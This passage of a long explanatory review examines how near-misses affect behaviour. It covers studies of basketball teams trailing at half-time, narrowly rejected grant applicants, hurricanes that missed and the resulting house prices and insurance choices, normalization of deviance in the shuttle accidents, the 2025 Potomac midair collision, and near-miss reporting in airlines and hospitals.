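There are seldom enough people right beside the cutoff, so researchers include others a little further away and fit a line on each side. The method then estimates the gap between the two lines where they meet the cutoff. For a match with a half-time score, the equation is:

Y = α + τT + β₁X + β₂TX + ε

Y is 1 if the home team wins and 0 if it loses. X is its half-time lead, which is negative if it is behind, and T is 1 if it is behind and 0 if it is ahead. β₁ is how much each extra point of lead adds to its chance of winning, β₂ lets that amount differ for teams that are behind, and ε covers everything else. τ, the number of interest, is the jump at the cutoff. If a home team's chance of winning approaches 58% as its lead shrinks to zero, but 63% as its deficit shrinks to zero, τ is five percentage points.

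The method works only if the teams just behind and just ahead are equally good on average. Researchers can partly check this by looking for a jump at the cutoff in the teams' other results that season. They also have to decide how far from the cutoff a match can be and still be included. Including lopsided matches gives them more data, but a straight line may fit those matches badly and create a false jump.

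### Basketball teams that are slightly behind

In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) tested whether being slightly behind motivates people. They reasoned that a team treats its opponent's score as a reference point, so being a point behind feels like a loss and makes the players try harder. In more than 18,000 professional basketball games, teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead.

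In basketball, each extra point at half-time adds about four percentage points to a team's chance of winning. A team one point behind should therefore win about eight percentage points less often than a team one point ahead. In a 2009 version of their paper, Berger and Pope estimated that teams slightly behind won more often than expected, by about six percentage points in NBA games and about two percentage points in college games.

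The 6.6% estimate compares how often trailing teams won with how often a model expected them to win. In *More on the question of whether it's better to be one point* (2009), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the estimate with the researchers and suggested they make this comparison clearer. Otherwise, someone could think that trailing teams won 6.6 percentage points more often than leading teams. The raw difference between the two groups is much smaller, because the trailing teams' expected disadvantage offsets most of their gain over the model's prediction.

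In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (2020), Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder repeated the test with about 185,000 matches in four sports. They chose high-scoring sports because a team trailing in a low-scoring one may have little chance of recovering, which could discourage it. The table gives the estimated jump in percentage points, with a plausible range for the true figure. A positive number means being slightly behind helped.

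| Matches | Berger and Pope | Klein Teeselink and colleagues | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 1993–2009 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| NBA, other seasons | – | 0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, 1999–2009 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
| College basketball, 2009–2020 | – | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| Women's professional basketball | – | 6.0 | −8.4 to 20.4 |
| Australian football | – | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
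| American football | – | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | – | 3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches | – | 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.3 |
| All except those Berger and Pope studied | – | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

The NBA result therefore holds up in the original seasons, but the effect did not appear reliably in any of the ten new sets of matches. Several were too small to be informative alone, but together they are strong evidence against a general effect as large as Berger and Pope's. If being slightly behind raised the chance of winning by 5.8 percentage points in every league, there would be only a 1.7% chance of finding no reliable effect in any of the ten sets.

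The evidence about the NBA is less clear. The estimates of 8.3 and 0.9 are uncertain enough that their difference could be due to chance. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues combined all the NBA seasons, they found a statistically significant jump of five points. However, they found no reliable effect on who won the third quarter, when a team that had just spent half-time thinking about its narrow deficit should have been most motivated.

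Pipke (2025), in *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning*, examined 546,628 professional games and found the effect in American basketball in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and more recently in leagues outside the United States. He thinks it weakened in the modern NBA because leading teams learned to counter their opponents' extra effort. This could be true, but the same explanation could be given for a missing effect in almost any league. It would be more convincing if changes in leading teams' tactics predicted where the effect would disappear.

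### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Narrowly missing a research grant is a near-win with much larger consequences than a bad first half of a match. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists whose proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored close to the funding line. They compared those who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one, and followed both groups for ten years.

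The narrow losers received fewer grants at first than the narrow winners but published as many papers. After the researchers matched the groups on characteristics such as earlier publications, 16.4% of the narrow losers' papers were among the most cited, compared with 14.0% of the narrow winners'. The narrow losers' papers also had about 11% more citations on average. The regression-discontinuity estimate was higher, at 34%, but only just statistically significant.

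This comparison covers only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and narrowly losing once raised the chance of leaving it permanently by an estimated 12.6%. If the weaker scientists were the ones who left, those who remained would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing.

Wang and colleagues tried to allow for the loss of weaker scientists by removing narrow winners until the same proportion of each group remained. For example, if 80 of 100 narrow winners and 70 of 100 narrow losers were still active, they would remove ten winners. They chose the winners who had published the fewest hits but the most papers, which raised the success rate of those left. The narrow losers' odds of producing a hit were still about 17% higher. They concluded that the loss of weaker scientists could explain only part of the difference.

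Removing the weakest funded scientists to offset the higher dropout among rejected ones works poorly if the two groups stay for different reasons. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation in which rejection has no effect on anyone's work. Of every 100 funded scientists, 20 apply again, whatever their record. Of every 100 rejected scientists, only the ten with the most citations do. Removing the weaker half of the 20 leaves the best ten of an ordinary group of 20, who still have weaker records than the best ten out of 100.

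Traag and colleagues also analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among scientists near the funding line who applied again five years later, those who had been rejected had a higher citation rate in the intervening years than those who had been funded. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included everyone who had narrowly won or lost, whether or not they reapplied. The rejected scientists who reapplied also tended to have had more citations before they were rejected. Over ten years instead of five, the researchers found no advantage at any funder.

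These results suggest that the best rejected scientists are more likely to return, not that rejection makes scientists better. They don't completely settle the question for the NIH, because Wang and colleagues found no such difference in the earlier records of the scientists who stayed. The two studies also measured success differently, and Traag's group counted people as returning only if they applied to the same funder.

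Rejection seems to discourage some people from applying again. In Traag and colleagues' statistical model, a scientist of average quality had a 29% chance of applying again within five years after a rejection and a 36% chance after winning a grant. An average taken only from scientists who reapplied leaves out those who were discouraged. Averaging across roulette players similarly hides the few who bet in opposite ways.

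### Trying harder and misjudging the odds

The sports and grant studies compare narrow failure with narrow success, whereas most gambling experiments compare near-wins with full misses. A narrowly rejected scientist, unlike a narrow winner, has no grant, so any change in her work could come from the rejection or the lack of money rather than from how close she came. To measure the effect of closeness, researchers would have to compare her with someone whose proposal failed by a wide margin, but that proposal was probably weaker.

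These studies also measure performance rather than belief. A basketball team can play harder in the second half without thinking it has become more likely to win, and if the extra effort works, the players have made no mistake. A scientist who misses a grant by one point may be right to think that a slightly better proposal would succeed, since a close result in a task of skill is evidence of ability.

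A scientist who narrowly missed a grant would show a bias only if she overestimated her chances in the next round. Suppose scientists who missed by one point thought they had a 60% chance, but only 30% of them succeeded. If those who missed by 20 points judged their own chances correctly, the narrow miss would be a plausible cause of the first group's error. Neither grant study includes scientists' estimates of their chances, so neither can test this.

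In roulette, by contrast, a player is mistaken if she thinks 14 has become more or less likely because 13 just won. But moving her chip from 14 to 30 for that reason doesn't increase her expected loss, since almost every bet on an American table loses 5.26% of the stake on average. A near-win would cost her money if it led her to bet more or keep playing, and the Nevada records contain no evidence that it did.

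## Surveys and house prices after storms that missed

A hurricane that turns away at the last minute is a near-loss for everyone in its forecast path. Those residents spent days watching the storm approach, whereas participants in most experiments only read about one. Researchers have asked residents how worried they were, and have studied what buyers paid for houses in places that a storm narrowly missed.

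### Hurricane Dorian

On 29 August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit the middle of Florida's east coast. Between that evening and 2 September, interviewers telephoned 871 Florida residents in flood-prone areas, according to *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024). Dorian grew to Category 5, the strongest class, but its forecast path shifted away from the coast and it never came ashore in Florida. Some months later, 255 of the same people answered the questions again by telephone or online. *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), from the same research group, suggests that this was in February 2020.

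| Question about flooding at home | Change after Dorian missed |
|---|---|
| Worry about the danger, from 1 to 5 | Fell from 2.6 to 2.4 |
| Concern about the consequences, given how likely a flood is | No reliable change |
| Estimated chance of a flood each year | No reliable change |
| Estimated cost of repairs | No reliable change |

De Wolf and colleagues write in their discussion that all these measures dropped, but only the fall in worry was statistically significant (p = 0.017). With four independent measures, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level by luck. The researchers had predicted that worry would fall, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but they had also predicted that concern would fall.

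The question about the chance of a flood could have missed modest changes. People chose from seven categories, one of which ran from once in 10 years to once in 100. A resident who lowered her estimate from once in 20 years to once in 80 would have given the same answer both times.

The results are consistent with the Georgetown group's view that a near-loss makes people feel safer without changing how likely they think a loss is. But the first interviews took place while a hurricane was approaching, so people may have felt safer later because the storm had passed, not because the near-loss had made them complacent.

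To show complacency, researchers would need to find that worry fell below its level before Dorian formed. If these residents normally averaged 2.4, their worry had returned to its usual level, but if they normally averaged 2.6, the near-loss may have reassured them. No earlier survey of the same people shows which is true, and there was no comparison group from a part of the coast that Dorian never threatened.

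The storm seems to have raised people's worry about flooding. Those who answered during parts of the second and third days were more worried than those who answered at the very start. People whose homes had flooded before were also more likely to worry less afterwards, perhaps because the approaching storm had brought back memories.

Fear of storms also fades when there has been no narrow escape. Wong-Parodi and colleagues (2024), in *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, surveyed residents of Florida and Texas repeatedly over five years and found that their sense of personal risk declined. The researchers concluded that people think about the risk mostly in terms of recent or approaching storms. Stanford University's summary, *Hurricane risk perception drops after storms hit, study shows* (2024), describes this as a drop after storms that hit. However,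 the researchers measured personal risk partly by whether people agreed that preparing a household reduces damage and injury. Someone who lost faith in preparation could stop agreeing with that while fearing hurricanes as much as ever.

The Dorian sample has other limits. Only 12% of the people the interviewers approached took part in the first survey, and almost half of those who did were 65 or older, compared with about a quarter of people in Florida's coastal counties. Fewer than a third of the first survey's participants answered the second. The dropout can't explain why people who answered both surveys changed their answers, but those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

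The largest reported change was in risk attitude. De Wolf and colleagues say that average risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and conclude that people became more willing to take risks once the threat had passed. But respondents rated their willingness to take risks, and in the published coding 10 means very willing. On that coding, the fall means that people became more cautious, so the conclusion is right only if the researchers reversed the scale before averaging. Botzen, Mol and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers of natural disaster risk-reduction actions and their temporal dynamics*, also report a decline in risk aversion, but they used the same two surveys.

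Botzen and colleagues found that people's risk perceptions were more closely related to the emergency measures they took as Dorian approached than to protective measures taken well before the storm. A small fall in worry by February might therefore make little difference to whether someone floodproofs her walls that spring, but it would matter more if it lasted until the next hurricane approached.

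### Why economists study undamaged houses

House prices show what people do when a lot of money is at stake. If buyers think a street has become more likely to flood, they should offer less for a house there. But a hurricane can also lower the price of a house by damaging it, so economists look at undamaged homes, where any fall in price is more likely to come from what people learned or felt.

Researchers can't simply compare house prices before and after a storm, because mortgage rates and local jobs change too. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The example uses invented prices for a county that a hurricane narrowly missed.

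| | Average price before | Average price after |
|---|---|---|
| Homes outside the flood zone | $180,000 | $198,000 |
| Homes in the flood zone | $200,000 | $187,000 |

Homes outside the flood zone rose in price by 10%. If homes in the flood zone had risen by the same percentage, they would have reached $220,000. They sold for $187,000, so the method estimates that the near-loss lowered their price by 15%. Comparing only flood-zone prices before and after the near-loss would have given a drop of 6.5%.

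Researchers usually estimate this from individual sales with an equation such as:

ln(price) = α + β₁F + β₂A + β₃FA + γX + ε

F is 1 for a home in the flood zone, A is 1 for a sale after the storm, and both are otherwise 0. X stands for features such as size and age. β₁ is the price difference between the flood zone and elsewhere before the storm, β₂ is the change in the rest of the market after it, and β₃ is the extra change in the flood zone. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the price, a β₃ of −0.163 means a fall of 15%.

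The method assumes that prices in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the storm. Homes in flood zones are often close to the sea, so growing demand for sea views could hide some of the fall in their prices. The method also doesn't detect fear that lowers prices equally in both groups. For example, if the hurricane had lowered all prices in the county by 10%, β₃ would be zero.

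### Lee County after Hurricane Andrew

In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew crossed Dade County in southern Florida with gusts of almost 200 miles per hour. It destroyed 25,000 homes and damaged another 100,000. Lee County, on the state's Gulf coast, was undamaged. Hallstrom and Smith (2005), in *Market responses to hurricanes*, estimated that house prices in the parts of Lee County most exposed to storms then fell by at least 19% relative to the rest of the county.

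An earlier report, *Designing Benefit-Cost Analysis for Homeland Security Policies* (Smith and Hallstrom, 2004), explains the approach. The researchers used homes that sold at least twice between 1983 and 2000, so they could compare each home's price with its own earlier price. A house with a fine view usually has it at both sales, so the view doesn't distort the change in price. They tested whether prices grew more slowly for homes in the official flood zone that sold once before Andrew and once after.

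They did the same in Dade County, excluding the most heavily damaged areas, and estimated falls of 34% to 44%. The effect in Lee County was slightly less than half as large. This fits the idea that people learn from a nearby disaster but learn more from living through one, although the Dade estimates may also partly reflect remaining damage.

A fall of 19% is large for a storm that did no damage. On a $200,000 house it is $38,000, which would earn $1,900 a year at 5% interest. A buyer who expected a flood to cost her $95,000 and cared only about the average loss would want that discount if she thought the yearly chance of a flood had risen by two percentage points. The official flood zone begins at a yearly chance of 1%, so for some homes this would mean tripling the estimate, from 1% to 3%. Smith and Hallstrom had no survey of buyers' beliefs, so they could not check whether anyone's estimate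 had risen that much.

Most of Andrew's damage came from wind, so buyers who saw the damage in Dade County had reason to worry about houses both inside and outside the flood zone. The method subtracts any worry common to both, so the full reaction could have been larger than 19%. But it is also less clear why a windstorm would have made the flood zone in particular so much less attractive.

### Hurricane Floyd and later storms

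Bin and Polasky (2004), in *Effects of Flood Hazards on Property Values*, studied 8,000 home sales in Pitt County, North Carolina, between 1992 and 2002. Homes in the floodplain sold for less than similar homes elsewhere, and the gap grew after Hurricane Floyd in September 1999. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma (2018), in *Flood Risk and Salience*, put the price drop after Floyd at about 8.3% and list the study with research on near-losses. But Floyd flooded much of Pitt County, and some buyers may have paid less for homes because they had been under water. The study is therefore weaker evidence about near-losses than the Lee County result.

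Bin and Landry (2013), in *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums*, studied Pitt County again using more storms. They found no discount for homes in the flood zone before Hurricane Fran in 1996, but estimated a 5.7% fall in their prices after Fran and an 8.8% fall after Floyd. According to Bakkensen and colleagues, the discount had disappeared after five or six years.

Bakkensen and colleagues studied Florida, where seven hurricanes and tropical storms struck in 2004 and 2005. They excluded counties with 500 or more flood insurance claims and compared the neighbouring counties, which they called near-miss counties, with counties further away. In the near-miss counties, prices in high-risk flood zones fell by 3.5% relative to prices in lower-risk zones, while in the more distant counties they rose by 4.3%. They subtracted the second change from the first and concluded that the near misses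 had lowered prices in high-risk zones by about 8%.

More than half of that 8% therefore comes from a rise in places that the storms never approached. The estimate is right only if flood-zone homes in the near-miss counties would otherwise have risen in the same way. The effect also peaked years after the storms, although we might expect fear to be strongest just after them. It was 6.6% in 2005, 14.3% at its peak in 2009 and 3.8% in 2012. Bakkensen and colleagues suggest that people take time to move house, and that wary buyers from the damaged counties arrived gradually. But Florida's housing market was also doing very badly in 2009, and the crash may have affected flood-zone homes differently in different counties.

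Floodplain homes that stayed dry in a 1994 flood in Albany, Georgia, seem to have kept their value. Tropical storm Alberto caused the flood, which killed 15 people and displaced almost 22,000. The Wharton Risk Center's *Seeing is Believing?* (2015) describes a study that used a map of where the water had reached. Just after the flood, flooded homes in the floodplain sold for 48% less than dry homes outside it, and flooded homes outside the floodplain sold for 36% less. Floodplain homes that had stayed dry showed no significant fall in price. The discounts on the flooded homes disappeared after about six years.

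Atreya and Ferreira (2015) are more cautious in the summary of the journal version. They report a much larger discount for flooded homes than for floodplain homes that stayed dry, which is consistent with a small effect on the dry homes.

Lee County and Albany may differ because the Albany flood showed which houses stayed dry, while Andrew never reached Lee County and so gave buyers no such evidence. If a great flood reaches the next street but leaves a house dry, buyers learn that the house may stand on higher ground than the official map suggests. That is a good reason to pay more for it, and could offset the fear of living near a river that has just killed 15 people.

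| Place and storm | Estimated effect on flood-zone homes | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Lee County, Andrew | Down at least 19% | – |
| Pitt County, Fran and Floyd (some homes flooded) | Down 5.7% and 8.8% | Gone after five or six years |
| Florida counties next to damaged ones, 2004–05 | Down about 8% | Down 3.8% by 2012 |
| Albany, homes that stayed dry | No significant fall | – |

### Insurance after a narrow escape

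Records of flood insurance also suggest that a disaster nearby makes people more careful for a while. In a 2014 paper on floods across the United States, Justin Gallagher found that insurance purchases jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually returned to their earlier level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones. Many of these communities were never in danger, so their experience was a near-loss only in a loose sense. Still, their residents did the opposite of the participants who bought less insurance after reading about a storm that spared them.

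Years without a loss seem to reassure people, as the experiments would lead us to expect. PreventionWeb describes research on Florida by the insurance scholar Eckles, who found that people gradually cut their insurance cover as a disaster faded from memory. Eckles thinks that after each year without a loss they decide they had overestimated the danger, although one such year is weak evidence. This research is about years without losses in general, so it doesn't show whether a narrow escape reassures people more than a year with no storms at all.

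People also drop insurance for reasons unrelated to how safe they feel. E&E News' *31% of homeowners in Dorian's path had dropped flood insurance* quotes an analyst who attributes the drop to premiums, which rose sharply after Congress reduced discounts in 2012. A researcher who saw only the fall in cover might mistake it for complacency.

After a storm misses, people may also cancel their flood insurance because they regret paying for it, even if they are as afraid of floods as before. In the first Dorian survey, which Botzen reports in *Household Flood Preparedness During Hurricane Dorian*, 29% of people had chosen to buy flood insurance, 14% had it because they were required to, and 50% had none. People who expected to regret paying for insurance in a year without a flood were less likely to have bought it. These figures come from a single survey, so they don't show whether anyone cancelled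 after Dorian.

### Evacuation after a false alarm

In the summer of 1996, South Carolina ordered people on the coast to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents and reported in 1998 that the first false alarm was not an important factor in whether people left the second time. The finding is encouraging, but people may not notice or admit that an earlier escape influenced them.

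However, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, probably because people had begun to ignore the warnings.

A false alarm can teach people something different from a near-loss. If sirens sound and no tornado forms, residents learn that the warnings are unreliable and can reasonably trust them a little less. But the warning was justified if a tornado passed the end of the street, because the danger was real. Researchers who count both events as false alarms could find an average effect that doesn't describe how people respond to either one.

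### Comparing real storms with written ones

House prices fell after these storms, even though near-losses made people in the experiments take fewer precautions. This may be because Andrew and the Florida storms of 2004 and 2005 were catastrophes in neighbouring counties. News from Dade may have affected people in Lee County in the same way that the neighbour's crushed car affected readers of the written stories, by making Andrew look like a disaster that almost happened there.

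Economists could test this by studying hurricanes that threatened a coast and then weakened at sea without hurting anyone. If prices in the flood zone did not fall, damage in neighbouring areas would be a good explanation for the price falls elsewhere. Dorian would not be an ideal case, because it devastated the Bahamas before it turned away from Florida.

House prices also depend on the few people who are buying or selling. If five of a hundred houses on a street are sold in a year, the other 95 owners may feel safe and stay. A buyer may be new to the state and know about hurricanes only from the news. She may also offer less because she expects higher insurance bills, even if she doesn't think a flood has become more likely. In the experiments, by contrast, participants make choices about a home they imagine they already have.

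Real buyers may also have had more to learn than participants who were told the probability of damage. Florida had few hurricanes in the two decades before Andrew, and Smith and Hallstrom note that American households typically stay in an area for about seven years. Many people in Lee County had probably never experienced a severe storm. Bakkensen and colleagues also cite a survey in coastal Rhode Island in which 70% of people underestimated the flood risk to their own property. If buyers in Florida had made the same mistake, a fall in price after a near-loss could have been a correction. Bakkensen and colleagues say they can't tell whether buyers corrected a mistake or overreacted.

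The speed at which the discounts disappear is harder to defend. In the earlier example of the river that rose within an inch of the top of the levee, the near-loss raised the resident's estimate of a flood from 3% to 4.3% a year. If the next six years bring neither a flood nor another close call, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate only to about 3.8%, so she should still be more worried than she was before the river rose. Buyers in Pitt County, however, stopped asking for a discount after about six years.

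## Accident records and near-miss reports in organisations

An organisation that launches rockets or runs an airport can have hundreds of near-losses, while a householder may live through only one or two from storms. In an organisation, many people also share the decision about what to do after each one. Investigators of major accidents often find that the organisation had survived the same danger many times before.

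### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken through the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing.

Foam had hit shuttles since the early flights, although NASA's original requirements allowed no debris strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission. On 10% of the flights with visible evidence, it came off the left bipod ramp, the same part of the tank that shed the piece that destroyed Columbia.

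After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, gave investigators NASA's response to foam damage as an example of good practice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, large pieces of foam had damaged an orbiter, and NASA had put a camera on the next flight and traced the damage to the tank. Finding the source was real progress, but it did not make the next piece of foam harmless. The Board concluded that people throughout NASA had tolerated the problem without enough engineering evidence. It also found that NASA still did not fully understand why foam came off on almost all flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

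The safe landings were weak evidence that foam was harmless. Even if each piece that came off the ramp had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, managers would have had a 35% chance of seeing ten harmless ones in a row.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern in a 1996 book about Challenger, which NASA lost because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. She called it the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a process in which an anomaly "incrementally became redefined as normal". It also notes that Vaughan wrote most of the Columbia board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so that chapter is not an independent test of her theory.

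Suppose engineers decide that a seal may wear by up to one millimetre. After a successful flight, they find 1.2 millimetres of wear. They study the seal, conclude that it still had some margin and raise the limit to 1.2. Next time they find 1.5 millimetres and compare it with the new limit rather than the original one. After several flights they may accept three millimetres, which they would have rejected at the start. They may have made each decision carefully and written down their reasons.

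The near-miss bias is a mistake in one person's judgement, like the generous ratings people gave a lucky mission manager, whereas normalization of deviance is a change in a group's standards over years. An engineer who joins in the tenth year may never have heard of the early near-losses, and she approves a flight because the wear she measures is below three millimetres. Her colleagues misread those lucky escapes before she arrived and built their mistake into the limit she uses.

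Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which information fails to pass between the layers of an organisation. An engineer may be worried about foam while the manager who approves the launch reads only that the team has the problem under control. This can happen even if both of them judge the evidence they have seen without bias.

A course on the near-miss bias might therefore help a manager judge one lucky flight but leave a bad limit in place. To correct the limit, the organisation would have to return to the original requirement and ask what evidence justified each change. Vaughan points out that NASA had many chances to do this during the years of warnings before both shuttle accidents.

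### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath planes landing on runway 33. The route's maximum height was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying over the riverbank at the maximum height would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach.

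Several organisations had records of earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |
| Cockpit instructions to avoid a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 |
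| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |

Six weeks after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced a count of 15,214 encounters between planes and helicopters (FlightGlobal). These involved 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport, and not all were near-collisions, because in some cases the helicopter pilot could see the plane and steered clear of it. The 85 closest encounters, about one in 11,000 flights, are a better guide to how often the aircraft came dangerously near each other. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that early and later counts conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

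The larger number does show how much the airport relied on visual separation. By default, controllers kept a plane and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. But if the helicopter pilot reported seeing the plane and asked for visual separation, the pilot became responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applied. This let controllers handle more traffic.

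The NTSB applied Vaughan's term to the way the use of visual separation had changed. Pilots were supposed to identify the plane before asking for visual separation. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes replied before he had seen a plane if he knew it was far away. Controllers assumed that a pilot who asked had found the right plane. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded he had not positively identified it. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that because visual separation had worked so often, controllers could find it harder to notice when something was going wrong.

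Many of the safe flights had hardly exposed the helicopters to the danger. One Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times but had met a plane landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times. Each time he neared the runway's approach path, the tower had told him to wait. He said it had "never even crossed his mind" that he might conflict with a landing plane. His experience was good evidence that controllers usually held helicopters back, but almost no evidence of whether the route was safe when they didn't.

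After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled no response from senior managers, although the NTSB could not find documents recording the requests. The group later asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, to mark areas of high collision risk as "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because it used that word for places on the ground.

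In *Lessons learned in blood*, a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tinsley argues that organisations often fail to make needed changes after near-losses. She blames dysfunctional leadership in some cases, but also sees more basic psychological causes. The Washington accident seems to involve both. Psychology may explain why pilots trusted a route that had always worked, but it doesn't explain well why managers failed to move the route, because the controllers had recognised the near-loss as a warning and told them.

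### What accident records leave out

Investigators choose these cases because they ended in disaster, so the reports don't show how often the same warnings were not followed by one. If 100 airports have frequent close encounters between aircraft and one has a collision within ten years, investigators will write a long report about that airport but not about the other 99.

The same problem affects research on normalization of deviance. Engineers relax some limits because the limits were too strict, and nothing bad follows. The shuttle accidents show that relaxing limits after a few successes can end in disaster, but not how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all such decisions, including those that saved money and harmed nobody.

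Comparing airports would help, but the available measures can mislead. Modern airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It does not give these instructions to planes descending below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms there. Around Reagan airport it gave 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, which an analyst could easily have taken as a sign of safety. The collision happened at 278 feet, where the system could not have recorded a similar near-loss.

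### Missions and airlines that avoided disaster

Researchers can avoid part of this selection problem by using records that organisations keep whether or not an accident happens. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, published online in 2013, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers studied reports of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions. An anomaly is anything that does not work as planned, such as an instrument that switches itself off and then recovers.

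Researchers found that people reported more anomalies when the project had higher stakes, and also when the organisation had a stronger safety climate, meaning that staff believed their managers valued safety. This suggests that whether an engineer treats a brief fault as a near-loss depends on both the fault and what the organisation seems to care about.

Reports of anomalies are an imperfect measure of how well people recognise them. An expensive spacecraft may have more instruments that can fail and more engineers watching them, so it could produce more reports even if engineers on every project were equally alert. Experiments can remove this difference by describing the same near-loss to everyone and changing only what the organisation says about safety or the project's importance. The researchers ran experiments after studying the NASA records, and *Using organizational messages to improve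 the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) examines messages that managers could send their staff.

Such a message should help people tell a lucky project from a sound one. Suppose that without it they raise concerns about 50% of lucky projects and 10% of sound ones. If the message raises these figures to 80% and 40%, people have become more suspicious of everything, and the gap is still 40 percentage points. If it raises them to 80% and 12%, people have become much better at noticing luck. An experiment that described only lucky projects could not distinguish these results, because the figure would be 80% in both cases.

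Airlines have an even stronger reason to learn from near-losses, because they have so few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk in US commercial aviation at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), they found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but after near-losses only when there were obvious signs of serious danger.

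According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines made improvements after a fire on board or ice on the wings, because both had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to events that had not yet caused an accident, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still. The researchers advised airlines to re-examine events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees often, a concern similar to Vaughan's.

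Airlines can reasonably give priority to fires. If one fire in 100 leads to a crash but only one unwanted roll in 100,000 does, an airline with limited staff should spend more time on each fire. Neglecting rolls is an error if they are more dangerous than airlines assume, and the absence of past accidents is weak evidence that they aren't. If one roll in 1,000 led to an accident, there would still be a 61% chance of no accidents in 500 rolls.

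To define a near-loss, researchers at Georgetown University quote the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which covers events that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". They take this to mean lucky escapes, but it also includes cases in which a trained crew or a backup system prevented an accident. An airline might be right to worry less about those.

Chance also makes it difficult to measure what airlines learn from accidents. An airline with two accidents in one year will usually have fewer the next year even if it changes nothing, because two is an unusually high number. Researchers have to allow for this before they credit the improvement to learning.

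### When more reports are a good sign

A hospital can learn from a near-loss only if somebody mentions it. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung, Amy Edmondson and others (2021) examined who would do so in a department that treats cancer with radiation. They measured psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it.

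The 78 participating staff read five scenarios. One described ordinary care, three described events that came progressively closer to harming a patient, and one described actual harm. In *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, Gaskell quotes the researchers' explanation that staff could interpret the middle three as either vulnerable or resilient near misses.

Staff who felt more psychologically safe were more willing to report the three near-losses, and this link was stronger for events that had come closer to harm, possibly because such events are more embarrassing to admit. A nurse who notices a wrong dose just before the machine starts may expect more blame than one who finds it the day before.

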